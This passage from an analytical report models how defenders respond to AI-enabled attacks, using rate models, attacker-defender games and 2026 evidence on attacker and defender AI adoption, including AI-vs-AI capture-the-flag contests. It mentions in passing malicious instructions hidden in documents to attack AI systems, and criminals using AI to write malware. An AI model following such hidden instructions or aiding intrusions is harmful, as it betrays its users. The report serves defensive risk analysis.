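| Added: attackers also exploit and leave twice as fast | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 6.6 |
| Added: and new flaws appear twice as fast | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 34 |
| Added: as in the paper, but defenders divide their effort evenly | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 3.8 |

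When every process runs twice as fast, the expected number of exploits per flaw is again 34. Twice as many flaws appear each week, so total weekly exploits double, just as they quadrupled when Yun and colleagues made everything four times as fast. Speeding up attack and defense equally changes the outcome for a single flaw only if some other part of the system does not speed up with them.

As the third row shows, attackers in the model who exploit a flaw faster do less harm, because they leave sooner and draw in fewer others. Cosandal and colleagues derive and point out this strange effect. It makes sense for a thief who robs one victim and disappears, but not for a group that keeps using a working exploit against hundreds of victims, as in the PaperCut campaign.

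No flaw can cause infinite harm, since the number of vulnerable computers is limited and criminals lose interest. Cosandal and colleagues also analyze a version in which fewer new attackers take up a flaw as time passes, and the expected number of exploits is then always finite. The infinite result is better read as a warning that, close to the boundary, a small change in any of the three rates can multiply the expected harm many times. An estimate that fixes the defenders' rates at slightly wrong values could therefore be far too high or far too low.

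The bottom row of the table may be the most useful for threat models. Cosandal and colleagues prove that if the discovery and patching rates share a fixed budget, defenders suffer the fewest exploits when the discovery rate equals spare patching capacity. In the doubled case, defenders have far more patching capacity than they need and too little discovery. Shifting some effort from patching to discovery, with the total unchanged, lowers the expected number of exploits from infinity to about four. This assumes that a unit of discovery uses as much of the budget as a unit of patching, which is rarely exactly true. But a security team that saw its patchers idle while attackers kept finding flaws first would presumably make a similar shift.

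In all of these models, attackers act at rates fixed in advance, whatever the defenders do. Real attackers might notice that defenders are searching harder for flaws and switch to stolen passwords. Predicting that switch requires a strategic model.

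## Modeling attackers and defenders who anticipate each other

A strategic model predicts how attackers will respond to a defense, based on what each side wants and knows. Attackers might, for instance, search harder, wait or pick another victim.

### The dispute over bioterrorism

Terrorism analysts have argued for years about whether risk estimates need models in which attackers and defenders anticipate each other. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used an event tree, a method borrowed from the study of nuclear accidents, to compare the risks from terrorist use of 28 biological agents. The tree splits an attack into steps, such as the choice of agent and target, and gives each branch a probability. Intelligence analysts supplied the probabilities for the terrorists' choices.

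In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, objected to these fixed probabilities. Unlike a cooling pump in a power plant, terrorists observe defenses and adjust their plans. The committee wanted the probability of each choice terrorists make to be "an output of analysis, not an input". Suppose the government buys a vaccine against one agent. With fixed probabilities, the estimated risk falls for that agent and stays the same for the other 27, even though terrorists who know about the vaccine may switch to one of them.

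The committee advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected this and other faults. It proposed three kinds of model to explore alongside event trees:

- a decision model, in which terrorists choose whatever best serves their own goals
- a three-level model, in which the defender invests visibly, the attacker responds, and the defender then limits the damage with what it has bought
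- a game between the two sides that allows for chance in how much harm an attack does.

DHS (2008), replying to a draft, said its analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and decisions when they estimated probabilities. It also thought the proposed models made terrorists too clever, because a group would have to know which attack was most harmful in order to choose it, and even the government's models couldn't always predict that. DHS said the models should use the harm that terrorists expect to cause, but it had no data on those expectations.

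DHS also commissioned a note from two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who consulted seven experts. Five agreed that event trees are useful for assessing terrorism risk, and the other two wanted to supplement them with other methods. Ezell and von Winterfeldt argued that attack probabilities apply to a stated baseline of defenses, and that analysts should reassess them when defenses change. They thereby conceded much of the committee's point. An event tree can describe the risk today, but analysts comparing ten possible defenses would have to work out how terrorists would respond to each one and then estimate a new set of probabilities for it.

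*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) made the argument in a journal, and *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) answered it there with hypothetical examples. In one, a terrorist can try attack A, with a 30% chance of success, or attack B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can either reduce the death toll of one attack to 100,000 or reduce the toll of both to 200,000. An analyst who expects the terrorist to choose B would defend only against B.

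But the terrorist may be able to find out beforehand whether a plan will work, and change plans if it won't. The table extends Brown and Cox's figures to show expected deaths in three cases. If both plans would work, the terrorist chooses A.

| What the terrorist can test first | Defend against B only | Defend partly against both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attack | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| B | 180,000 | 144,000 |
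| Both attacks | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know what the terrorist can test can keep expected deaths to at most 144,000 by splitting the defenses. If the terrorist can test nothing, though, splitting them adds 60,000 expected deaths. Brown and Cox recommend this kind of hedging over acting on a single best guess.

They also doubt that analysts can solve the problem by thinking like terrorists, which Brown and Cox say may be "worse than useless" when attackers know something the analysts don't. In another invented case, 46% of past type A attacks succeeded but only 11% of type B, so A looks more dangerous. The analysts don't know that skilled attackers had nearly always used A and unskilled ones mostly B:

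| Attackers | Success with A | Success with B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 50% | 91% |
| Unskilled | 5% | 10% |
| All | 46% | 11% |

Both kinds of attacker succeed more often with B. If stronger defenses against A pushed everyone to B, the overall success rate would rise from 29% to 49%. The 91% comes from only 11 attempts, so it could be far from the true rate. Even so, the analysts could not have seen the danger from the combined figures, however carefully they studied them.

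DHS said publicly that it would adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later assessments, DHS having commissioned the review itself.

### A choice between two targets

A simple example shows the effect of switching. Suppose an extortion group can attack either a bank or a hospital, and a security team can protect only one of them. The table gives the expected loss, in millions of dollars, for each combination of attack and defense. For simplicity, we assume the group gains whatever the victim loses.

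| | Group attacks the bank | Group attacks the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Team protects the bank | 2 | 5 |
| Team protects the hospital | 8 | 2 |

With no protection anywhere, the group would attack the bank and take $8 million. A model that holds the attacker's choice fixed predicts that protecting the bank will cut the loss to $2 million. But the group sees the protection and attacks the hospital for $5 million instead, so the defense saves $3 million rather than the predicted $6 million.

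The team can do better by hiding its choice. If it protects the bank two-thirds of the time, at random, the group can expect $4 million from either target:

bank: 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 8 = 4

hospital: 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 2 = 4

This is the team's part of an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. The group's part is to attack the bank one time in three. The saving is now $4 million, still less than the fixed-attacker model predicts. Hiding the choice is realistic for a monitoring team that can move between networks, but hardly realistic for a new security gate.

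How much the defense saves depends on the group's next-best target. If an attack on the unprotected hospital also yielded $8 million, openly protecting the bank would save nothing. If the hospital yielded less than $2 million, the group would stay with the bank and the fixed-attacker model would be right.

### Deterring an attacker who moves second

In a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game, one side commits first and the other responds. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, use one to ask how much a defender must spend to make an attacker give up. They focus on attacks on AI systems, such as malicious instructions hidden in a document, but the model would also apply to ordinary software flaws.

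The defender first buys two capabilities: a discovery rate m, at which it finds and fixes a flaw before anyone exploits it, and a repair rate μ, at which it ends a break-in. The attacker sees both rates and chooses a search effort a. The two sides then race to find the flaw. Each unit of effort costs the attacker c and adds r to the rate at which the attacker finds flaws, and access to the system is worth v per unit of time:

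attacker's payoff = (v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − c × a

The first term is the value of a break-in, given how long it is expected to last. The second is the attacker's chance of winning the race, and the last is the cost of searching. The defender wants to minimize the sum of its spending on the two capabilities and its expected loss from break-ins.

Majumdar and Chavan prove that the attacker's best choice is not to search at all if

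m × μ ≥ v × r / c

Otherwise, the chance of a break-in is 1 − √(mμ/θ), where θ is the right-hand side. The effects of discovery and repair multiply because finding flaws sooner makes a break-in less likely, and ending a break-in sooner makes it less valuable.

In the paper's illustrative units, both rates start at 1 and θ is 4, so the chance of a break-in is 50%. The next table applies the formula to a defender who doubles the discovery rate, first at the original search cost and then after AI cuts that cost to a quarter.

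| Attacker's search cost | Chance of a break-in before | After, if the attacker's effort stays fixed | After, if the attacker adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 29% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 60% | 65% |

At the higher cost, the attacker responds to better discovery by searching less, so the defense works better than a fixed-attacker model predicts. At the lower cost, the attacker searches more to keep up, so the defense works less well than predicted. In this model, a small improvement in discovery makes the attacker search more if the chance of a break-in is above 50%, and less if it is below 50%.

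Cheaper attacks also make deterrence harder. The defender can deter the attacker by doubling both rates at the original attack cost, but must quadruple them after AI cuts that cost to a quarter, which may cost more than the break-ins would. When Majumdar and Chavan cut the attack cost to an eighth of the original, the defender's best plan was to put all new money into repair. The chance of a break-in was still about 73%, but the expected time under attack was 0.30 units, compared with 0.79 if the defender could invest only in discovery. The defender's total cost, including losses, was 4.10 instead of 6.57.

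These numbers are not based on attack data. The game also covers only one opportunity to attack, and a deterred attacker then drops out of the model. In the two-target example, that attacker would attack the hospital instead, so deterrence that is worth buying for one organization may do much less for society.

### Hidden takeovers

The leader-follower game assumes that the defender knows when a break-in has happened. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) studies what happens when nobody can tell. Most of the researchers worked at the security company RSA. *FlipThem*, which extends the game to several resources, mentions that RSA was the victim of a targeted attack in 2011.

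In FlipIt, an attacker and a defender compete for control of one resource, such as an administrator's password. Either can take control at any moment, for instance by stealing the password or resetting it. A player learns who was in control only by making a move. Each player's payoff is the share of time they are in control, minus the cost of their moves.

In the simplest version, both sides move at regular intervals but neither knows the other's dates. If the defender moves more often, each break-in lasts on average half of the defender's interval, so:

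attacker's share of time in control = defender's interval / (2 × attacker's interval)

Suppose a reset costs the defender the value of one day of control, and a break-in costs the attacker the value of five days. Suppose AI then cuts the attacker's cost to the value of two days.

| Case | Defender resets every | Attacker breaks in every | Attacker in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 days | 50 days | 10% |
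| AI helps the attacker, defender doesn't adjust | 10 days | 6.3 days | 68% |
| AI helps the attacker, both adjust | 4 days | 8 days | 25% |
| AI cuts both sides' costs by 60% | 4 days | 20 days | 10% |

The first, third and fourth rows are equilibria. In the second row the attacker moves more often, so the formula with the two intervals swapped gives the defender's share. A model that keeps both sides' pace fixed misses the effect of AI entirely, and one that lets only the attacker adjust gives the attacker a 68% share, nearly three times the 25% that results when both adjust. If AI cuts both costs equally, both sides move more often and the attacker's share doesn't change, just as when attack and defense speed up together in a rate model.

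A defender who can commit to a schedule does better still. Suppose a break-in is worthwhile to the attacker only if it gives more than two days of control on average. If the defender resets the password slightly more often than every four days, a break-in lasts less than two days on average, so the attacker gives up, with almost no extra work for the defender. However, the attacker must not learn the dates. An attacker who stole the password just after each reset would get nearly four days of control. Random reset times prevent this, but the average interval must then be under two days to deter the attacker, because a break-in right after a reset lasts one full interval on average.

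Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) applied the game to resetting passwords, replacing encryption keys, refreshing virtual machines and auditing cloud services. The game suits these tasks because each move restores full control, but a password reset does little good if the intruder has already copied the files or installed another way in.

### Uncertainty about the other side

All these games give the defender a precise idea of what the attacker wants. Adversarial risk analysis drops that assumption. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes it as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis that doesn't require the two sides to share the same knowledge. The defender's analyst works in four steps:

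1. Describe what the attacker may want, know and be able to do, with a range of possible values for each uncertain quantity.
2. Draw one set of values at random and work out what that attacker would do against a given defense.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and use the share of draws in which the attacker makes each choice as its probability.
4. Calculate the expected loss, and compare it across the available defenses.

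In the two-target example, suppose the team protects the bank but doesn't know how much the group could gain from the hospital. Some groups avoid hospitals, and others expect them to pay quickly. The team considers any gain from zero to $5 million equally likely. The group can get $2 million from the protected bank, so it prefers the hospital in 60% of draws. If the hospital would still lose $5 million in an attack, whatever the group gained, the expected loss is:

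0.6 × $5 million + 0.4 × $2 million = $3.8 million

That is nearly twice the $2 million the fixed-attacker model predicts, though less than the $5 million lost when the group is sure to switch. If the team protected the hospital, the group would always choose the bank and take $8 million.

This method partly satisfies both sides of the bioterrorism dispute. The analysis produces the 60% probability of switching, as the committee wanted, and that figure changes with the defense. The method also allows terrorists to be wrong about which attack would do the most harm, as DHS wanted. But it still needs data that DHS said didn't exist, and the 60% is only as reliable as the range assumed for the group's gain. If that gain could be anything up to $10 million, the probability of switching would be 80%.

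The attacker may also predict what the defender will do by guessing what the defender expects the attacker to do. An analyst has to stop this chain of guesses at some point, usually after one or two rounds, and the conclusion can depend on how many rounds the analyst includes.

### Inferring the lead from attack dates

Another approach avoids guessing at motives by using the dates of past attacks. Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Pattern in Escalations in Insurgent and Terrorist Activity*, studied fatal attacks by insurgents in Afghanistan and Iraq and by terrorist groups elsewhere. They call the attackers the Red Queen, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in the same place, and their opponents the Blue King. Both sides keep adapting, and the attackers strike more often the further they are ahead. The time between attacks follows a simple curve:

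gap after the nth attack = first gap × n^−b

The exponent b describes how the attackers' lead changes. If both sides adapt equally well, b is 0 and the gaps stay the same. If the lead grows steadily with each attack, b is 1. If the lead is equally likely to grow or shrink by the same amount with each attack, its typical size grows with the square root of the number of attacks, and b is 0.5. In that case, a first gap of 100 days would shrink to 25 days after the 16th attack and 10 days after the 100th.

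Johnson and colleagues fitted the curve separately to each province and group. They found that places with a longer first gap tended to have a higher b, meaning attacks there sped up more sharply, and suggested that the first few attacks could help forecast the later pace. Some of that pattern may be chance, though, because a first gap that happens to be long makes the later gaps look shorter by comparison, which raises the fitted b.

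The model is appealing for studying AI misuse because it needs only incident dates. It can detect that attacks are speeding up without assuming that defenses are fixed. But it infers the attacker's lead from the attacks, so it can't distinguish a more effective attacker from a larger number of attackers or from increased reporting by victims. It also doesn't represent choices explicitly, so it can't predict the effect of a new defense.

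### What strategic models demand

The most serious difficulty is that attackers' payoffs are mostly unknown. In Majumdar and Chavan's game, a defender who thinks searching costs the attacker four times as much as it does will buy only half the discovery and half the repair that deterrence requires. Criminals' income leaves some traces, such as ransom payments, so a modeler can at least estimate a range. Modelers have much less evidence about the payoffs of someone who wants to cause an epidemic.

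The models also assume that attackers understand the situation and choose well. Real attackers copy one another, misjudge defenses and keep using a method that once worked. A model with perfectly informed attackers will often overstate their success, as DHS complained. But some conclusions hold however rational the attackers are. In the two-target example, random protection holds the expected loss to $4 million no matter which target the group picks or why, as long as the group can't find out which target has protection that day.

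Some games have more than one equilibrium. Suppose two firms share a network, and an intruder who gets into either of them costs each firm $10 million. Protection costs $3 million per firm and works only if both have it. Each firm should therefore buy protection if the other has it, but would waste $3 million by buying it alone. In one equilibrium both firms buy protection, for a total of $6 million, and in the other neither does and they lose $20 million. The model doesn't determine which will occur. An insurer or regulator could ensure the first by requiring protection, but then the estimate depends on a forecast of whether it will.

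An equilibrium also describes what happens once both sides have finished adjusting, but AI may change their costs again before they do. In the FlipIt example, the attacker's share of control is 25% when both sides have adjusted but 68% while the defender still resets every ten days. If the defender takes a year to change its password policy and AI lowers the cost of attack every few months, the attacker's share may never fall to 25%. A modeler can instead simulate the game month by month, with each side responding after a realistic delay to what it last observed. Like the rate models, this simulation includes a response lag, so it requires measuring how quickly each side adopts AI.

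## Who has adopted AI faster, attackers or defenders

The SaferAI modelers left out defenders' responses partly because they expected attackers to adopt AI first. For cyberattacks, three kinds of evidence bear on that premise:

- use: which side works with AI tools, and for what tasks
- speed: how soon attackers exploit a flaw, compared with how soon defenders fix it
- harm: how many attacks succeed, and how much damage they do.

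Attackers' use of AI, the speed of their attacks and the harm they cause can each change without the others. A criminal who writes malware with AI may take as long as ever to break in, and a faster attack does no extra harm if the victim has already installed the patch. So even proof that attackers used AI first would not show how much protection their victims had lost.

The answer also depends on what counts as AI. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the think tank CNAS, starts from the premise that AI has traditionally helped defenders by letting them do more work and respond to attacks in real time. Attackers therefore had no obvious head start with older kinds of AI. The open question is which side has been faster to adopt language models and the agents built on them.

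### What attackers use AI for

The largest body of evidence on attackers comes from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each account's activity to techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue and gave the account a risk score out of 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model and its interface could contribute, and up to 30 for actual or potential damage. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

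Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack. Of the 832, 560 used AI to develop malware, but only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to others inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Over the year, activity shifted somewhat toward work inside networks. Use of AI to look up valid accounts there rose by 8.9%, while use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Even the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average, compared with about 20 for the most skilled, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

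The rise from 33% to 56% is harder to interpret, because the accounts are not a random sample of attackers. To be in the study, an attacker had to use Anthropic's models, get caught, and leave enough detail for investigators to identify the techniques. Someone running an open model at home is missing, and so is someone who asked two vague questions. If Anthropic got better at catching the riskier users, their share would rise even if attackers behaved exactly as before, as in this invented case:

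| | Low-risk accounts | Riskier accounts | Riskier share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All malicious accounts, in each half-year | 600 | 300 | 33% |
| Caught in the first half-year | 200 | 100 | 33% |
| Caught in the second half-year | 200 | 255 | 56% |

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. To explain all of it, the company would have had to become about two and a half times as good at catching riskier accounts without getting better at catching the others. That is a large improvement for one year, so some of the rise is probably real. Some of it may also come from more capable models. The score includes how much the model could contribute, so an attacker with the same plans would score higher after switching to a more capable one. For a threat model, that is still an increase in danger, but it doesn't mean that more attackers have adopted AI.

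The study also has no comparison group of defenders, and we can't tell from a percentage of banned accounts how many attackers there are or how many of them use AI. The study does show that attackers of all skill levels were using AI by early 2026, mostly for preparation.

Attackers have also begun to use AI to exploit flaws that nobody else knows about. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first such exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google discovered it and may have prevented that.

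### What defenders use AI for

Defenders' most visible use of AI is finding flaws in their own software. Microsoft averaged about 100 fixes a month before June 2026, according to figures from Cisco's Talos researchers cited in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026). It issued 975 in September and more than 1,400 in October. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the company credits language models for the volume of discoveries. By mid-October it had fixed more than 4,000 flaws in 2026, compared with 1,261 in its previous record year. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used AI to find and fix hundreds of flaws in a single release cycle, according to *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (APNIC, 2026).

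No published figure for attackers is close to Microsoft's fourteenfold increase within a few months. But Microsoft can pay people to check and fix what its models find, while many other software projects depend on a few volunteers.

Project Glasswing has produced findings much faster than software maintainers have fixed them. Anthropic began the project in April 2026 to let selected organizations search important software with its Mythos model, and it reports some of its own findings to open-source projects. The security company VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, of which 217 were marked as fixed, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Another 4,866 had gone to maintainers, Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. That would mean maintainers had fixed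 about 4% of what they had received. Since September the ledger had gained almost 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

These figures make defenders as a whole look slower than they are. As KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, the ledger covers only what Anthropic reports to open-source projects. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own products with Mythos and quietly fixes it, the ledger doesn't include it.

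Figures from open-source projects suggest that AI has moved the bottleneck from finding flaws to checking and repairing them. By VulnCheck's count, the curl project, whose software transfers data over the internet, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft did more of the checking themselves, reducing thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

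Some projects have adapted without using AI. Since October 26, curl has taken reports of low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more people can help assess and fix them, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). More than 90% of the reports it received in recent years were below high severity. The change lets the few people who handle confidential reports focus on the most serious flaws, but attackers can now read about the less severe ones.

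Defenders have been slower to use AI for monitoring networks and responding to intruders. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, another think tank report, finds that these tools have worked best in pilots and controlled settings, and that few organizations have deployed them at scale. It warns that attackers could move faster than defenders during the transition.

In a joint report in April 2026, three security organizations argued, like Kapoor and Narayanan, that attackers can adopt AI with less caution and bureaucracy than defenders, who also have to cope with the limits of patching. They wrote that organizations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term, according to CyberScoop's *Here's how cyber heavyweights in the US and UK are dealing with Claude Mythos*. Their argument explains slow deployment at a bank or a hospital better than it explains Microsoft, which is also a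 very large company.

### Time to exploit and time to fix

Attackers seem to have become faster. KIberblick cites VulnCheck's finding that the median time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) likewise concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

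The quickest attacks have not become much more common, though. The Next Web puts the number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication at roughly 200, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. If both findings are right, most of the acceleration is among flaws that attackers used to exploit later.

How dangerous 80 days is depends on how quickly the victim installs patches. A firm that installs every patch within 30 days would have patched before the typical attack in both years. A firm that takes 100 days would have patched before it in 2025 but after it in 2026, without changing anything. For that firm, assuming fixed defenses and an unchanged success rate would understate the risk.

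Comparable figures for defenders are missing. Microsoft's totals show how many patches it issued, but not how long it took to patch each flaw or how long customers took to install the patches. Installation could even become slower. Krebs notes that corporate security teams often have to test updates before installing them, and a batch of 1,400 puts extra strain on them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA now tells federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days, but that doesn't show whether they meet the deadline.

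Defenders sometimes have almost no time to respond before attacks begin. In November 2026, VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR, a medical records system that an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers use, and set up vulnerable copies as decoys. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours. Over the next 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses. This speed doesn't show that the attackers used AI, because attackers have long used automated scanners and fast attacks on a decoy don't reveal which tools produced them.

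### Whether harm has grown

By mid-November, VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 flaws in the public CVE catalogue for 2026. KIberblick gives a slightly lower count of 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI and says the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

If the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays steady while the number of flaws doubles, the number of exploited flaws also doubles. The table compares that calculation with CISA's government list of flaws with confirmed attacks, using the count in KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026).

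| Measure | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published flaws | 48,150 | 97,664 by mid-November | +103% |
| Exploited flaws, if the share is 1.4% in both years | about 670 | about 1,370 | +103% |
| Flaws added to the CISA list | 224 | 324 by late November | +45% |

Suppose one in 50 exploited flaws affects a particular company's systems. By the second row's figures, the company would have about 13 urgent patches to install in 2025 and about 27 in 2026. Its security team would notice the difference, even though the share of flaws exploited had not changed.

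The 1.4% figure may also rise, because attackers have had little time to exploit the flaws published after August. The public scoreboard Zero Day Clock counted 57,883 published flaws in the first eight months of 2026, so roughly two-fifths of the year's total appeared after that.

The percentage itself may be unreliable. Zero Day Clock avoids dividing one count by the other because published flaws have increased partly because more organizations can now issue catalogue numbers. APNIC adds that some organizations have been clearing backlogs and that many open-source projects are getting sustained attention for the first time. An increase in recorded flaws doesn't by itself mean software has become more dangerous.

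Different ways of counting also produce very different trends. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports that VulnCheck counted 422 exploited flaws for 2025, including only flaws published that year. VulnCheck's count of 1,363 for 2026 may include older flaws, so the two numbers don't show that exploitation tripled. VulnCheck also says the exploited share has been stable, which would be impossible if both numbers measured the same thing.

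The CISA list at least comes from one agency, and Hinton reports a similar comparison by Talos, which found that published flaws rose 105% in a year and additions to the list rose 37%. But the list is incomplete. In early December it included none of the OpenEMR flaws, which attackers had been exploiting for weeks.

If patching capacity had stayed fixed while flaws doubled, the arrivals-minus-patches rule would predict that exploited flaws more than doubled, but the like-for-like counts show a smaller rise. Defenders may have increased their capacity, as Microsoft clearly did, or attackers may have lacked the people or the interest to exploit every available flaw. The evidence isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, but in either case an estimate that assumes fixed patching capacity would be too high for this period.

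It is also unclear how much AI has contributed to the harm. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. So flaws found with AI seem to be neither mostly trivial nor unusually dangerous. A VulnCheck researcher quoted in Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026) concludes that AI has so far helped more with researching flaws than with exploiting them. The figures fit that conclusion but don't prove it, because they record how defenders found a flaw, not how attackers exploited it.

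All these measures count flaws rather than victims. One flaw might let attackers into a single company or into hundreds, so the damage could rise much faster or much more slowly than the number of exploited flaws.

### Contests between AI agents

Real-world statistics reflect differences in budgets, motives and reporting as well as in AI adoption. Experiments can remove those differences by giving both sides the same AI. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cybersecurity AI* with attack-and-defense capture-the-flag contests, in which each team protects its own computer while trying to break into the other team's and find hidden files.

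The experiment consisted of 23 matches of 15 minutes each. In every match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines. Each team had one attacking and one defending AI agent, all running Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent could log in to its own machine as an administrator, while the attacking agent had only the other machine's network address. The contest platform regularly checked whether each machine's services still worked and deducted points if they didn't.

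| Result | Teams (of 46) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the other machine | 13 | 28% |
| Patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54% |
| Patched a flaw and kept services fully available | 11 | 24% |
| Patched a flaw, kept services available and had no intruder | 7 | 15% |

Defenders look much better than attackers if success only requires a patch, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Their advantage disappears if services must also keep working, as a hospital's records system would need to during a repair. More than half the teams that patched something lost points for availability, often because the defending agent had also changed settings that didn't need fixing, such as those for remote login.

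Balassone and colleagues conclude that the two sides are nearly equal under these conditions. But with only 46 teams, the true difference could be anywhere from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favor to 22 in the attackers'. The two rates also measure different achievements, so equal rates would not mean that the sides were equally strong.

A threat model needs estimates of how often attackers get in and how much a defending agent reduces that. Attackers failed to get into 33 of the 46 machines, or 72%, a much better result for defenders than the 15% in the last row. Most of those 33 don't count as complete defenses because the defender patched nothing or lost availability. The match results also give no evidence that patching kept intruders out, since attackers got into 8 of the 25 machines with a patch and 5 of the 21 without one. This comparison may hide an effect of patching, because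 obvious flaws are easy for both sides to find and some break-ins may have happened before the patch. Measuring the defenders' contribution would have required some matches in which attackers faced machines with no defending agent.

The contests also differ from real attacks in ways that could favor either side. The short matches left little time for attackers to carry out attacks with many steps or for defenders to test a repair. People sometimes had to redirect the agents. The model dates from May 2025 and is now far behind the best models. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents and has an interest in defenders adopting it.

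*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) compared models in a second set of contests, using 20-minute matches on ten machines. GPT-5 won four and Alias Robotics' own model won two. Each model both attacked and defended, so the score measures which model was better overall, not whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

### Why reliability matters more to defenders

The problem with availability fits an argument that Lohn (2025) made in *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* a few months before the contests. Attackers can usually try another exploit if one crashes, but a defender who installs a faulty patch may cause the outage an attacker wanted. An AI system that is inventive but careless is therefore more useful for attack than for defense, and Lohn complains that developers get more recognition for new abilities than for consistency.

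Lohn collected published arguments for why attackers or defenders have the advantage and asked how AI at various levels of ability would strengthen, weaken or change each one. The longer version, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists 44 expected effects. They don't give a single answer about which side gains, because attackers and defenders have many different goals. For example, if AI made every activity cheaper, defenders would save more because they currently spend more, but attackers could use their savings to attack more often.

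Lohn argues that defenders can gain more from AI than attackers if their AI is reliable and if they can keep up with newly discovered flaws and methods of attack. Their advantage would come from controlling the systems where the attack takes place, which lets them slow it down. They can lock an account after several wrong passwords, limit suspicious connections, or require a person to approve the deletion of important files. Defenders can also run large models on their own servers, while an intruder may have to use a small one to avoid setting off alarms.

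In 2026, Lohn's second condition seems to hold for some defenders but not others. Microsoft seems able to keep up with the flaws discovered in its own code, but many open-source maintainers do not. Even a good patch may have to wait because installing it means restarting a system that people need. Lohn therefore recommends funding ways to update software while it runs, as well as software whose security can be proved mathematically, so that AI has fewer flaws to find. There is little evidence on the first condition, reliability, beyond the contests, which used an old model.

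### The premise for cyberattacks

Whether attackers or defenders adopted AI faster depends on the task and on which defenders are compared. Large software companies were probably ahead of most attackers in using AI to find flaws during 2026. Attackers were already using AI to write malware and work inside victims' networks while many comparable defensive tools were still in pilots. AI may have done little so far to speed up the customers who have to install the software companies' patches, and those customers are the ones criminals extort.

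A modeler can therefore assume different rates of adoption for different steps of an attack. For ransomware against small firms, they could reasonably assume that vendors find and patch more flaws than in 2025, but keep the firms' installation times fixed until someone measures an improvement. The model should also allow for attackers exploiting some published flaws sooner. The evidence doesn't justify leaving out every improvement by defenders, at least for attacks that exploit software flaws. An attacker who logs in with a stolen password doesn't need a flaw, so we can infer little about that risk from Microsoft's 1,400 fixes.

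## How much time and feedback defenders get in different kinds of misuse

Software companies learn about new flaws every day, and banks see attempted fraud every day. Health agencies, as far as anyone knows, have never had to stop an epidemic that somebody started with AI's help. Even if all these defenders had equally good AI tools, they would not have the same chance to learn from attacks. Whether a threat model should treat defenders as fixed or adapting therefore depends on the kind of harm.

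### Four variables

Four things determine how much defenders can do before most of the harm occurs:

- frequency: how often attacks happen, and so how often defenders can learn from one
- visibility: whether defenders notice an attack and recognize what is new about it
- response time: how long they then need to get a defense into wide use
- severity of the first success: whether a single successful attack is already a catastrophe.

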